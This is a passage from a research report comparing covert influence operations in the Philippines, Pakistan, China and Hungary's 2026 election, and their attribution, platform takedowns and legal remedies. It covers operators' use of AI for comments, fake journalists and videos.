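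DFRLab concluded with moderate confidence that the network might be run or supported by the army's 2nd Civil-Military Operations Battalion, which works against the rebels south of Manila, or by people affiliated with the battalion. For example, the Facebook page of one of the battalion's companies followed two of the network's pages, each with fewer than 200 followers. Another company's page was one of only 35 followers of an account that had taken part in a related one-day campaign about the South China Sea. Some accounts also displayed army uniforms or listed the armed forces as their employer, but DFRLab gave this less weight because anyone can invent a Facebook profile.

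DFRLab found evidence linking the operators to the battalion but did not establish that the armed forces as an institution had ordered their activity. It could not rule out that the operators were unpaid supporters of the battalion or a private communications firm working on its behalf.

An earlier case makes the army link more plausible. In September 2020 Facebook removed 57 accounts, 31 pages and 20 Instagram accounts in a network that had also red-tagged government critics, according to DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets linked to the Philippine military* (2020). DFRLab traced one account to a man named Cabales, the registered owner of a website belonging to the Civil-Military Operations Regiment, GMA News reported. The battalion in the 2026 study is part of that regiment. The armed forces said at the time that Facebook had removed none of the accounts they maintained, according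 to Rappler's *Police, military deny hand in busted Facebook propaganda network*. But they acknowledged that an officer had maintained one of the removed accounts, according to ABS-CBN News' *AFP admits one of its officers maintained account taken down by Facebook*.

The Chinese network was easier to identify because researchers had been studying it for years. DFRLab matched 50 Facebook profiles to Spamouflage, a pro-China network that the firm Graphika first described in 2019 and that Meta has attributed to Chinese law enforcement. The profiles used the same hashtags as a wider set of Facebook accounts, which posted some of the same AI-generated images as Spamouflage accounts on X. Some of the profiles had previously posted about drug use in the United States or visa-free travel to China. Two displayed the logo of a shop that sells Facebook profiles on Telegram, so the operators probably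 bought some of their accounts there.

Chinese operators also knew less about local concerns. While the activists mourned the two students, most Spamouflage comments were about corruption and national leaders. A rare comment about the students misspelled one's name and wished that she would "live forever".

AI played a smaller part in both Facebook networks than in High Five. Both posted AI-generated images, though DFRLab didn't identify the tools used. But DFRLab described their comments as formulaic, and the domestic network repeatedly pasted the same text, whereas Comm&Sense had used a model to avoid such repetition. Spamouflage may have used AI for text elsewhere, since OpenAI found in 2025 that a network on X that somewhat resembled it had used the company's models to write posts about Philippine politics.

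### What the side-by-side comparison can show

Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) says the company acts against these networks whether they are "foreign or domestic". DFRLab reported no takedown of either the foreign or the domestic network, although both had used hundreds to thousands of profiles to coordinate reactions, a pattern it thought should be trivial for Facebook to notice. One of the domestic network's six pages disappeared during the research, but the operators may have deleted it themselves as a duplicate. Meta may have acted after DFRLab published, too late for Meta's August 2026 report, which mostly covered removals in the first half of the year.

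The comparison therefore counts against a simple version of the coverage gap, in which platforms remove foreign operations and leave domestic ones alone. Spamouflage accounts were still commenting even though the network is among the best-documented foreign operations.

The domestic operation was harder to attribute. DFRLab could compare the Chinese profiles with seven years of published research, and Meta had already established who was behind the wider network. For the domestic profiles, DFRLab had to build a case from likes and follows, and that case would have been much weaker if the army pages had not followed the network's pages. A more careful operator would have avoided that mistake. Spamouflage's operators could also have been more careful, but they would still have had to sound Filipino.

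The study can't establish whether Meta is better at catching foreign or domestic operations, because DFRLab could see only the accounts that Meta had left in place. If Meta had already deleted 90 percent of the Chinese profiles and 10 percent of the domestic ones, both networks would still have been visible in the comments. The study also can't show how common each kind is in the Philippines, because DFRLab was examining pages where both happened to appear.

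High Five is hard to include in the comparison because OpenAI could read the operators' requests and connect them to a company. An outside researcher would have seen accounts with no friends leaving short comments, and might have found the network without identifying the firm.

Engagement is also a poor measure of harm in the red-tagging case. The domestic network's pages had few followers and little genuine engagement, so it would probably score low on the Breakout Scale, as High Five did. But a comment that sways no voters can still endanger an activist if it persuades one violent person that the activist is a rebel.

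### Rules, detection and disclosure

Platform rules covered all six operations. Facebook and TikTok forbid fake engagement, and OpenAI's rules gave it grounds to ban Comm&Sense's accounts. The only enforcement DFRLab recorded against the domestic Facebook network was under an advertising rule. Facebook took down an ad attacking a student group because Ilahad, a page the network's accounts promoted, had bought it without labeling it as political. A correct label would have required the page to reveal who was behind it. Facebook could enforce this rule without deciding whether the advertiser was foreign, military or commercial, but the page stayed online.

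Defenders found different operations and missed some large ones. *Rewriting reality* (2025), from the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ), describes coordinated pro-Duterte accounts that presented investigations of the family as a plot involving the American "deep state". After Rodrigo Duterte's arrest, more than 80 percent of the narratives that VERA Files tracked favored him, according to the Influence Industry Project. Many of the posts behind them came from sincere supporters. But OpenAI caught the side that used ChatGPT, so High Five alone gives a lopsided picture of who was manipulating Philippine politics.

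Voters learned about the 2025 operations too late to take them into account. OpenAI released its findings on June 5, more than three weeks after the election, and didn't say when it had banned the accounts. Before the vote, Meta had announced that it removed "thousands" of fake accounts and pages, according to *Meta takes down 'thousands' of fake accounts, pages*. The High Five commenters may have been among them, but the total doesn't identify any campaign.

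### What the government could do

In the 2025 campaign, the Commission on Elections banned deepfakes and "false amplifiers", such as bots and trolls, for the first time. The commission and the government's cybercrime agency also used a commercial monitoring service to look for viral misinformation and threats to the election, according to Arizona State University's *Country Profile Philippines*. The ban seems to fit the TikTok networks that supported particular candidates. It's less clear that it covered High Five, because neither Marcos nor Sara Duterte was on the ballot. The Legal Network for Truthful Elections warned in *Meta Oversight Board Philippine Case on Political Misinformation* (2025) that the commission's policies relied on campaign law that might be inadequate for modern disinformation. The domestic Facebook network was active a year after the election, when campaign rules were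 even less useful.

Outside elections, the authorities say they have almost no power over such operations. "We have no legal basis or legal cover to go after troll farms," Melvin Matibag, the head of the National Bureau of Investigation, told reporters in May 2026 (Escosio 2026, *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes*). Existing cybercrime law covers scams. Matibag said the bureau had nonetheless worked with Meta to remove more than 2,000 fake accounts since he took office, and had stopped reporting the removals. The public therefore can't check whether the bureau asks Meta to remove critics' accounts more often than supporters'.

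Foreign involvement has received more official attention. The House of Representatives was especially concerned about China's growing role in disinformation, according to CSIS's *Midterm Outlooks*. A senator accused the Chinese embassy of hiring InfinitUs Marketing Solutions, another Metro Manila firm, to run trolls, which the firm denied. The Philippines also contributed to a database of Chinese operations kept by a US State Department office until Washington closed the office in April 2025, according to Interaksyon's *How China waged an infowar against U.S. interests in the Philippines*. InfinitUs and Comm&Sense are both local marketing companies, and the alleged difference is their clients' nationality.

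Congress is considering bills that would let officials order the removal of disinformation and would fine or imprison those who refuse. Press freedom advocates object to the vague definitions, and some of the bills would impose the maximum penalty on journalists (Chua 2026, *More moves to regulate online disinformation*). The Presidential Communications Office launched its own campaign against fake news in March 2026, a few months after it denied paying commenters.

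A government with the power to remove disinformation would have little incentive to use it on High Five or the domestic Facebook network, because both supported the government. The journalist Regine Cabato, who wrote the Influence Industry Project's account, recommends rules on campaign finance and platform transparency instead of broad censorship laws. Requiring disclosure of payments for political promotion could have applied to Comm&Sense and its client without any official judging the comments' content. This requirement would do much less about soldiers posting for free.

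## Pakistan: a military network aimed at its own citizens

Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) attributes a network of fake accounts to Inter-Services Public Relations (ISPR), the media wing of the Pakistani armed forces. Meta removed the network in the last quarter of 2025. Meta named the military outright, whereas DFRLab could connect the domestic Philippine network to an army battalion only with moderate confidence.

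The operators posed as residents of Balochistan, a southwestern province where separatists have long fought the state. The army therefore had a motive to show that ordinary Balochs supported the central government. On January 31, 2026, soon after the removal, the Baloch Liberation Army attacked at least fourteen places in the province, and the violence lasted nearly six days in at least two districts, according to Imtiaz Baloch's *Operation Herof-2* (2026).

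The small network had 23 Facebook accounts, 8 Pages and 14 Instagram accounts, and it spent about $3,000 on ads, mostly in Pakistani rupees. The fake accounts had Balochi names and stolen photographs of people in regional dress. They posted Balochi flags and praised Balochi culture, and some, such as "Abbas Bugti", claimed to be activists or journalists. The accounts also managed the Pages, placed the ads and spread the content, much of which came from a blog called "The Balochistan Diaries". The blog had its own website and accounts on X and YouTube.

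Follower counts are the only public measure of the network's reach. About 64,000 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and about 5,000 followed an Instagram account. Meta didn't say how many of these followers were real, how many people saw the posts, or whether anyone outside the network shared them. It judged that an Iranian network in the same report had failed to gain traction, but made no such judgment about the Pakistani one. There is no public evidence that the campaign changed anyone's mind about the government, and nobody seems to have studied whether it did.

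### From choosing targets to faking interviews

The operators used AI at almost every stage, including to identify potential targets and to develop and promote the website. They used language models to write polished articles, posts and comments in several languages, including English and Urdu. They used video generators to create photorealistic "journalists", who appeared in interviews on the network's Pages. The accounts also commented on other people's posts, apparently with AI-written text, to praise the government and criticize Pakistan's regional rivals.

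The interviews are the biggest change from older government networks, many of which used AI only for profile pictures. A fake reporter used to have to be played by an actor or stay off camera. An actor costs money and might later be recognized or talk to a real journalist.

Meta didn't explain what it meant by "targets". If the operators were looking for receptive readers, they were doing ordinary market research. If they were looking for critics to attack, the activity is more serious, because the operators work for a state that can also arrest those critics.

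The investigation began with information from another company, which Meta did not name. The tip may well have come from an AI company that had seen requests to choose targets and draft articles, since people do that work before anything reaches Facebook. It could also have come from another social media platform. Meta might not have found the network alone, because 45 accounts and Pages are easy to overlook among billions.

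Meta stated that its policy "applies equally to both domestic and foreign influence operations". The case supports that claim on enforcement, since Meta removed accounts that a military ran in its own country and said whose they were. It is weaker evidence on detection, because Meta depended on someone else to find the network.

### How strong the attribution is

Meta's report doesn't explain how its investigators connected the accounts to ISPR, so outsiders have to judge the claim mainly by whether it fits what they know about the agency, and it does.

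In April 2019 Facebook removed 103 Pages, Groups and accounts that it linked to ISPR employees, according to its *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (2019). The operators ran military fan, Kashmir community, hobby and news Pages. DFRLab's *Pakistan Army's Covert Social Network* found too little public evidence to fully prove the attribution, although the content was consistent with ISPR's behavior. In 2021 Facebook removed another network, which it linked to people associated with AlphaPro, a Pakistani public relations firm. According to Graphika, the network targeted Pakistanis as well as English, Pashto and Arabic speakers abroad, and Facebook found some links to the 2019 accounts.

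Drop Site News' *Secret Pakistani Program Directs Military Officers to Attack Social Media Critics*, based on a leak from inside the military, reported in 2024 that ISPR had enlisted thousands of serving officers in an "Army Agahi Network", or Army Awareness Network. Officers received approved messages from their superiors and posted them under aliases, with biographies such as "freelance writer" or "foodie". They attacked judges, journalists and supporters of Imran Khan, the imprisoned former prime minister. The source of the leak said the work broke the officers' oath to stay out of politics.

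Drop Site News withheld the leaked data to protect the source, so readers can't check most of it. Geoff Golberg, an outside specialist, reviewed some of the posts and concluded that the accounts did not look authentic, because many amplified the same messages and followed one another. One of the journalists who wrote the article had been targeted by an account in the network, which gave him a personal stake. Nothing published connects these officers to The Balochistan Diaries. But if the leaked data is accurate, ISPR was already running fake accounts against Pakistanis on a much larger scale before Meta found the Balochistan Diaries network.

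### Who investigates the army

Only governments can prosecute the people behind a network, so Meta says it shares leads with law enforcement "when appropriate". When the military runs the operation, giving a lead to the national authorities could alert the operators or expose the people who reported them.

In April 2024, an account that Drop Site News tied to the officers' network posted the US green card of Babar Sattar, a judge on the Islamabad High Court, along with photographs of property allegedly owned by Sattar's family and rumors about the judge's private life. Sattar had signed a letter accusing intelligence agencies of interfering in cases involving Khan. The High Court directed several agencies to investigate the campaign against the judiciary, including Inter-Services Intelligence and Military Intelligence, which are institutionally close to ISPR. The civilian Federal Investigation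 Agency also opened an inquiry. State institutions therefore do not always all support a covert campaign, but a judge who wants to expose one may have to rely on agencies that have strong reasons to keep it hidden.

The military called the Drop Site News article disinformation, moved to ban the outlet in Pakistan and said it would sue. ISPR does not appear to have replied publicly to Meta's report.

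Officials have said much more about foreign operations. On November 29, 2025, in the same quarter that Meta removed the Balochistan network, ISPR's director general told senior journalists that accounts run from abroad were spreading fake propaganda, and he mentioned Baloch separatist accounts in Europe (ARY News, *DG ISPR sees foreign hand behind social media campaign targeting Pak Army*, 2025). In *Disinfo campaign busted*, the state news agency, Associated Press of Pakistan, accused Indian and Afghan operators of posing as Iranians in a campaign whose early posts appeared about two weeks after Meta's report.

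In July 2026 the information minister, Attaullah Tarar, went further and announced an arrest, as Geo News' *Suspect held for running India-linked digital disinformation network* (2026) reported. Pakistan Today's *Attaullah Tarar* (2026) reported his allegation that bot farms, AI content and money from India had supported a campaign linked to a banned group in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. Apart from the Indian money, the alleged methods were much like those Meta had attributed to ISPR four months earlier.

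Some of these accusations may be true, since Pakistan has enemies who run covert campaigns. But the tools used to support them are poorly suited to finding domestic operators. ARY News' *X transparency update uncovers foreign-backed anti-Pakistan campaign* describes officials using X's location information to argue that foreigners ran accounts posting about Balochistan. A fake Baloch journalist's account run from an army office in Pakistan would correctly show up as Pakistani, so this method would not flag it.

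Domestic actors can also smear their opponents as foreign-backed. The Diplomat's *The Great Balochistan Propaganda War* (2025) describes thousands of pro-state accounts that attacked the Baloch Yakjehti Committee, a protest movement, with doctored images and fake audio. In one fabricated recording, the activist Mahrang Baloch seemed to ask for 200 million rupees in foreign funds. Under a law that punished only foreign influence, such a recording could help to prosecute its victim, but the law would not cover the domestic actors who made it.

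Local reporters might expose such campaigns, but the authorities repeatedly cut off the internet in Balochistan. Global Voices' *The politics and people behind Balochistan, Pakistan’s internet shutdowns* (2025) found that the shutdowns kept journalists there from verifying or filing stories in real time. Foreign governments have little reason to expose the campaigns themselves. When reporters asked about Pakistan's disputed 2024 election and the treatment of the military's opponents, a US State Department spokesperson replied that the United States takes no position on the country's internal politics. The work is left to foreign companies, researchers and exiled or overseas media, who depend heavily on leaks.

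### Other governments that deceived their own citizens

Pakistan's network is the only one of Meta's six recent domestic cases that the company traced to a national government, but Meta had removed many government-linked networks before it. Nimmo and Agranovich named Malaysia, Nicaragua, Thailand and Uganda in 2022, and Meta also removed such networks in Ethiopia, Sudan and Azerbaijan in 2021. In early 2023 it removed operations linked to governments or ruling parties in Cuba, Serbia and Bolivia, according to JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023). The Cuban accounts had AI-generated profile pictures and called the government's critics "worms".

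Nicaragua is the best documented of these cases. According to Meta's *October 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report*, employees of the telecommunications regulator ran most of the network from the postal service's headquarters in Managua. Smaller groups worked from the Supreme Court and the social security institute. They posted from nine to five on weekdays, with a dip at lunch.

The network started in April 2018, when the government was repressing student protests. Some accounts posed as students from a university at the center of the protests, while others called on "the people" to act against the protesters. By 2021 about 585,000 accounts followed its Pages, roughly nine times as many as followed the Pakistani Pages.

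The Nicaraguan operators also tried to use Facebook's rules against their critics. They reported activists, independent media and ordinary users in bulk, hoping Facebook would delete their posts. Facebook rejected most of the reports, including at least one attempt to remove photographs of what seemed to be the troll farm's office. Meanwhile, a Page called "Nicaragua Fake News" accused the opposition of spreading falsehoods.

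In 2021, Meta said it worried more about such cases than about other domestic ones because governments can "combine deceptive techniques with the real-world power of a state". It removed both the Nicaraguan and Pakistani networks, the first under its former rule on government interference and the second under its general policy on coordinated inauthentic behavior.

AI could make influence operations like Nicaragua's harder to expose. An operation that fills offices with staff has many people who might take a photograph or talk to a reporter. Meta found part of the Nicaraguan network by reading public reports about it, and the Pakistani officers' network became public because one participant objected. If operators use software for most of the writing and a generated face for interviews, a few trusted people may be enough to run the operation. That matters most in state operations, where outsiders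 can't count on the police to investigate.

### China's "cyber special operations"

So far, China's security services seem to have added AI to a large staff instead of using it to replace people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish status reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against domestic and foreign adversaries. According to one report, the user's province alone had 300 operators, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese open-weight models that they could run on their own machines.

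The user also asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister soon afterwards. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

The domestic side combined online posts with physical pressure. The user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. Officers might also make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. In one case, plainclothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed them and circulated the pictures online as if the posters were genuine. Operators also spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America documented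 such a rumor on the Chinese internet in 2023, which gives the user's account some independent support.

OpenAI could not confirm everything the user claimed, and an official writing for superiors has an incentive to exaggerate. But some of the figures are unflattering enough to be believable. One unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3 percent, received more than 300 shares or comments. Yet the reports also described dissidents who had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that likes and retweets are therefore the wrong measure of such operations, as they were for red-tagging in the Philippines.

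The user described millions of posts on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat, compared with tens of thousands on foreign ones. Weibo and WeChat answer to the same state that employs the operators, so they are unlikely to publish takedown reports on those operators. OpenAI learned about the domestic side because one person chose ChatGPT to edit their paperwork, while colleagues used models that no American company could monitor.

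## Hungary's April 2026 election

Many of the covert campaigns in Hungary's 2026 election favored the people in power, as the military's network in Pakistan did. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán and his Fidesz party had governed since 2010. On April 12 they faced Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider whose Tisza party had become a serious rival in only two years. Tisza won 55.8 percent of the domestic party-list vote and 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, according to *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail*, a study by the Budapest research institute Political Capital.

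Google and Meta had stopped accepting political ads in the European Union in September and October 2025 because they did not want to comply with new EU transparency rules. In the first nine months of that year, Fidesz and its allies had spent €9.2 million on ads on the two companies' services, 87 percent of all political ad spending on those services in Hungary. After the ban, anyone who wanted to run political ads on Facebook had a reason to disguise the ad, the advertiser or both.

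### What TikTok and Meta each disclosed

A few days before the vote, TikTok said it had acted against six covert networks aimed at Hungarians, according to The Record's *TikTok removes covert networks ahead of Hungary vote as disinformation concerns grow*. Most of the networks favored Fidesz, but some of the smaller ones criticized Fidesz and Orbán. TikTok had also banned more than 300 accounts since December for impersonating candidates and elected officials. Earlier, it had reported a pro-Fidesz network of 95 accounts with more than 131,000 followers, according to Daily News Hungary's *TikTok now warns users of Hungarian government-related content*.

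The Record did not report a country of operation, operator or client for any of the six networks. The networks show that covert campaigners worked for both sides, mostly for Fidesz, but not that the campaigners were Hungarian.

Meta's August 2026 report, by contrast, described only Russian operations aimed at the election. Meta's findings and TikTok's could both be accurate, because the pro-Fidesz networks on TikTok may not have used Facebook, or some may have been Russian too. But Google's bulletins for the same months list domestic activity in Hungary, and Hungarian researchers found many hidden political advertisers on Facebook. Meta removed many of their ads individually under its ban on political advertising, and a report on networks doesn't include removals of that kind.

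### Four anonymous pages in one constituency

The best-documented case took place in Pest County No. 5, a constituency of about 76,000 registered voters where the Fidesz candidate was the justice minister, Bence Tuzson. *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) examined four Facebook pages that aimed 662 ads at the constituency's five municipalities. All four pages promoted AI-generated videos, and nobody has identified the people who ran them.

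| Page | Created | Ads | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nem a mi háborúnk (Not Our War) | December 20, 2025 | 379 | Realistic war scenes, close to Fidesz's main campaign theme |
| Tiszta Jövőt! (For a Clean Future!) | February 17, 2026 | 50 | Realistic fakes of two local candidates, for the Democratic Coalition and against Tisza |
| Kutyakalandok (Dog Adventures) | February 19, 2026 | 121 | Cartoons for the Two-Tailed Dog Party and against Tisza |
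| Nem a mi utunk (Not Our Way) | February 27, 2026 | 112 | Realistic war scenes, several identical to those of Not Our War |

The pages Dog Adventures and For a Clean Future! posed as supporters of small opposition parties, and both parties denied any connection. One cartoon claimed that Tisza only barks, while the dog bites. The candidate with the most votes wins the seat, so each vote that moved from Tisza to a small party would have helped Tuzson. The small parties suspected Fidesz, according to EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a brief based on the work of the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz. Their suspicion is reasonable, but Fidesz's motive doesn't establish that it ran the pages, and Voltsichina and colleagues did not claim that the four pages had a common origin. Tuzson lost to the Tisza candidate.

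The operators got around Meta's enforcement mainly through persistence. Meta removed 1 of the 70 ads that Not Our War launched in January, 175 of the 233 it launched in February and 65 of the 76 it launched in March. One of its videos told the story of a soldier and his wife through a pair of "Mr." and "Mrs." mugs. Meta finished removing a batch of ads for it on February 28, and the same day it reappeared on Not Our Way, a page created the day before. The new ad ran for almost four weeks and reached 76,831 accounts.

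Dog Adventures had at least one ad running every day for 50 days. In 111 of 116 cases, when one of its ads ended, another ad for the same video started that day or the next. Meta's public ad library doesn't always show why an ad stopped, so some of the ads may simply have expired.

Meta could enforce its advertising rule without determining who ran the pages or whether they were connected. Removal was therefore quick, typically within a day of a report, but each relaunched ad was a new case. By August 4, three of the pages were gone and the fourth was empty. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta removed them as a network or for some other reason, or whether the operators deleted them.

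### Troll farms and an AI news anchor

Other hidden advertisers worked on a larger scale. On March 30, a Facebook profile appeared under the name "Spingler Károly", with a photograph of a Russian businessman. Within days it had launched at least 34 pro-government or anti-Tisza ads for about €5,000, according to *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), in which the civil liberties group Liberties summarizes Hungarian reporting. Liberties put the audience at 6.8 million users or more. That figure probably counts the same people several times, because Facebook has only about 7.1 million monthly users in Hungary, according to the *Report by the Digital Services Coordinator in Hungary* (2026) from NMHH, the media regulator.

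The news site Telex reported on a Facebook troll farm connected to the broader pro-government camp. Its operators used fake or pseudonymous accounts to manipulate Facebook's recommendations and later ran ads. The alleged sponsor of some ads denied involvement. Lakmusz also found about 80 Facebook and TikTok pages that spread the ruling party's messages, according to EDMO's *A very busy week with political ads worth 2 million forints*. Some had links to pro-government figures, but Lakmusz couldn't establish who operated them.

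*Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary's Orbán* (Lee and Roache, 2026) identified 34 anonymous TikTok accounts that had received about 10 million views. The operators had created 22 of them within two days in January. One account posted six fake news reports about Magyar's supposed anger problems, in which an AI-generated anchor interviewed AI-generated experts, including a behavioral scientist who doesn't seem to exist. The reports drew 385,000 views. Other accounts used talking animals or an AI version of Johnny Depp who warned that electricity would cost more under Magyar.

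TikTok told Lee and Roache, of the news-rating company NewsGuard, that the accounts belonged to a covert operation it had already disrupted. The operators had evidently come back, and EDMO's *Orban has been defeated but what comes next* describes new profiles continually replacing the deleted ones. Lee and Roache could not trace the campaign's origin.

TikTok rejected another finding, from the Romanian news organization Context, which had identified 105 accounts that it considered a coordinated network. TikTok answered that it had detected no current violations. As with the Alice Guo accounts in the Philippines, outsiders lack the data to judge who was right. Voltsichina and colleagues couldn't tell whether TikTok had carried out a real investigation.

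### AI videos under the party's own name

Fidesz published the campaign's most notorious AI video openly. It shows a small girl waiting for her father to come home from war, then enemy soldiers executing him. The post by Fidesz's Budapest branch received 714,000 views, and the one on the party's main page received 842,000. Balázs Orbán, the Fidesz campaign director, posted a more deceptive video in October 2025, in which a realistic fake of Magyar talked about pension plans he had never announced.

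The National Resistance Movement, an activist group allied with Fidesz, comes closer to covert campaigning. In one of its AI videos, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, phones Magyar and orders him to send money to Ukraine. Viktor Orbán's Facebook page shared the video, and one of the group's founders was a candidate on the Fidesz party list. This still counts as open campaigning because readers could find out who was behind it. Between Meta's October ban and late March, the group launched 183 political ads on Meta's services, at an estimated cost of at least €200,000. Meta classified 84 percent of them as political, but often after they had reached a large audience.

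Pro-government media also circulated an AI-written "Tisza program" with absurd promises, such as a tax on pets. A court ruled against it, but a tabloid newspaper with the same claims still went to every household, according to EDMO's *Hungary’s 2026 election*. Lakmusz found far less AI content on the opposition side. Its main example was a media outlet whose videos repeated the Democratic Coalition's call to abolish postal voting for Hungarians abroad.

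Researchers disagree about how many people these videos fooled. Lakmusz thought most of them were easy to recognize as AI and didn't fact-check the plainly fictional ones. But in a Political Capital survey, 73 percent of social media users had seen manipulative AI content during the campaign. Of those, more than a third had been misled and another 52 percent were unsure whether the content was real. People may remember convincing videos better than crude ones, which could explain part of the difference. Whether or not the videos fooled people, their war theme didn't catch on, since the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026.

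TikTok treated openly pro-government publishers differently from covert accounts, labeling outlets such as Origo, Magyar Nemzet and Mandiner "Hungarian state-controlled media" and leaving them online. Such labels work for known publishers but do little about accounts whose owners TikTok doesn't know or won't disclose.

### Russian operations

Russian operators targeted the election. Doppelganger, a campaign known for imitating newspaper websites, went quiet in late January and returned in March with Hungary as a new target. Its ads accused Tisza of shady deals with Brussels. Meta removed a separate Russian network of 6 accounts and 4 Pages that had about 15,200 followers and had spent about $1,400 on ads. The Pages posed as Hungarian and Ukrainian media and sent readers to AI-generated stories on fake news sites. The operators had kept some Pages dormant for months, then renamed them at the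 same time just before the campaign.

This resembles the work of Storm-1516, a Russian group to which researchers attributed three campaigns in Hungary. Each used a new website to smear an opposition figure, and one falsely accused a priest who had criticized Orbán of pedophilia. Two of the stories reached around 100,000 people through Facebook ads, but the mainstream media picked up none of the three. Another Russian operation, Matryoshka, put the logos of real news organizations on invented stories about Ukraine. Its posts on X were in English and reached hardly any Hungarians. The operators seem to have emailed many of them to Lakmusz, possibly hoping that a fact-check would spread the story.

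EDMO judged that the Russian campaigns had much less reach than domestic disinformation. Known spending supports this, since the National Resistance Movement alone paid more than a hundred times as much for ads as the network Meta traced to Russia. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory reported that some experts estimated at least 90 percent of the disinformation was domestic. But no one could calculate the share precisely without knowing who ran the anonymous accounts, and the figure apparently includes what Fidesz published openly.

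### Why the same message points to two suspects

Fidesz, the anonymous TikTok accounts and the Russian operations all attacked Tisza, often by linking it to Ukraine or Brussels. An investigator might find a new account claiming that Magyar will send Hungarian men to the front. If contractors for Fidesz and for Moscow were equally likely to post this, the message would only make a Tisza supporter an unlikely author and would not help the investigator choose between the other two.

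Baltic News' *Study* reports that the firm Repsense found that official party accounts and pro-government media led the largest coordinated clusters of Kremlin-aligned content. Analysts therefore could not reliably identify Russian interference by a post's content, because much of Fidesz's own campaign was Kremlin-aligned, or by its language, because Russian Pages posing as local media also posted in Hungarian.

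Similar methods are only slightly better evidence of Russian involvement. EDMO noted that the TikTok network resembled earlier operations linked to Russian-style campaigns, but a Hungarian marketing firm can also create accounts in batches and generate a news anchor with AI. The Russian businessman's face on the "Spingler Károly" profile also proves little, because anyone can copy a photograph.

As with the Chilean channels in Colombia's election, the operators' location may not reveal the client. Researchers had found more than 550 fake accounts on X around the October 2025 Dutch election, most of them run from West Africa. Some of these accounts later boosted pro-Orbán and pro-Russian content in Hungary, according to Alliance4Europe (2026). Payment records, or logins that connect an account to a known operator, would be better evidence of who hired the operators, but usually only the platforms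 can see these. Meta said the Russian network had links to individuals in Russia but did not publish most of its evidence.

### Each side's accusations of foreign interference

On March 10, Magyar accused Fidesz of preparing a smear campaign, mainly on TikTok, with help from Russian intelligence. Journalists had reported that the Kremlin had endorsed a plan by the Social Design Agency, the company behind Doppelganger, and had sent a three-man team to Budapest. Many of these reports relied on leaks or anonymous European intelligence sources. Orbán's government called the claims a "leftwing fake accusation", and the Kremlin denied them. But a Russia expert at Mathias Corvinus Collegium, a college close to the government, warned of possible Russian interference on an unprecedented scale, according to Daily News Hungary's *Even a government-affiliated expert claims Russian interference is unprecedented*.

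Meta later found that Doppelganger had turned to Hungary that month, and TikTok confirmed that the 34 accounts were covert. Each finding supports a different part of Magyar's accusation, but nobody has publicly shown that Fidesz and Russian operators ran a covert campaign together.

Fidesz and its allies blamed Ukraine and the EU. When the investigative outlet Direkt36 reported an operation against Tisza's computer systems, government spokesman Zoltán Kovács replied, without offering evidence, that Ukrainian intelligence was responsible, together with members of the opposition and a journalist. *Ukraine-Linked Network Accused of Boosting Hungary’s Opposition*, in The European Conservative, reported that Mandiner and other outlets had alleged that a Ukrainian-linked network of fake accounts was helping Tisza.

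The most detailed evidence for this side is Pilkington's (2026) network analysis in *Külföldi információmanipuláció és beavatkozás*, published five days before the vote. It compared long-standing X accounts that focused on Hungarian politics with newer ones that posted about the election. The newer accounts connected Hungarian users to foreign accounts, several registered in Ukraine and some in Serbia and Georgia. Pilkington inferred that the newer accounts were probably part of a foreign operation.

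But a connection to a Ukrainian account is weak evidence of Ukrainian control, especially in an election where the war was a central issue. Villamor reported in *Hungary Report Claims Ukraine Interference in 2026 Vote* that the accounts were much more connected to one another than to the wider Hungarian debate. That could be a sign of coordination, but it also suggests that they reached few Hungarians. X had only about 790,000 monthly users in the country.

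Some foreign involvement was open, so voters knew who was behind it. US Vice President JD Vance visited Budapest in the last week of the campaign, endorsed Orbán and accused the EU of interfering. Opposition politicians objected.

### What the rules covered and who could enforce them

Platform rules again covered most of the covert activity, but Google removed none of the 15 banned political ads that Political Capital reported to it. The ads promoted a government petition, and Meta had removed nearly identical ones. Fidesz's unpaid AI videos fell mostly under Meta's rules on manipulated media, which normally call for a label.

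Defenders detected a good deal before the vote, and TikTok disclosed the six networks it had found in time for voters to hear about them, unlike in the Philippines. Meta says it acted against the Russian operations before the election, but it did not describe them until four months afterwards. It has published no comparable account of the Pest pages, so voters there had to rely on Hungarian researchers and reporters.

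The Hungarian authorities could do little. Campaign publications must name their publisher, but lawmakers wrote the campaign rules largely for broadcasters and the press. The regulator, NMHH, has no authority to identify disinformation or order platforms to remove content. Only the European Commission can enforce the EU rules that require the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections. The EU's separate rules on political advertising also apply to sponsors, but according to Liberties, Hungary had no working authority to enforce them during the campaign.

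Those powers would have belonged to a state led by the party that most of the covert campaigns helped. After the election, the small radical-right party Mi Hazánk took over the chair of parliament's National Security Committee. The party's leader called investigating foreign interference in the campaign one of the committee's most important tasks, according to Magyar Jelen's *Theater of Operations*. Such an inquiry would cover the four Pest pages only if their hidden owners turned out to have a foreign sponsor.

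## Romania's annulled 2024 election and European rules

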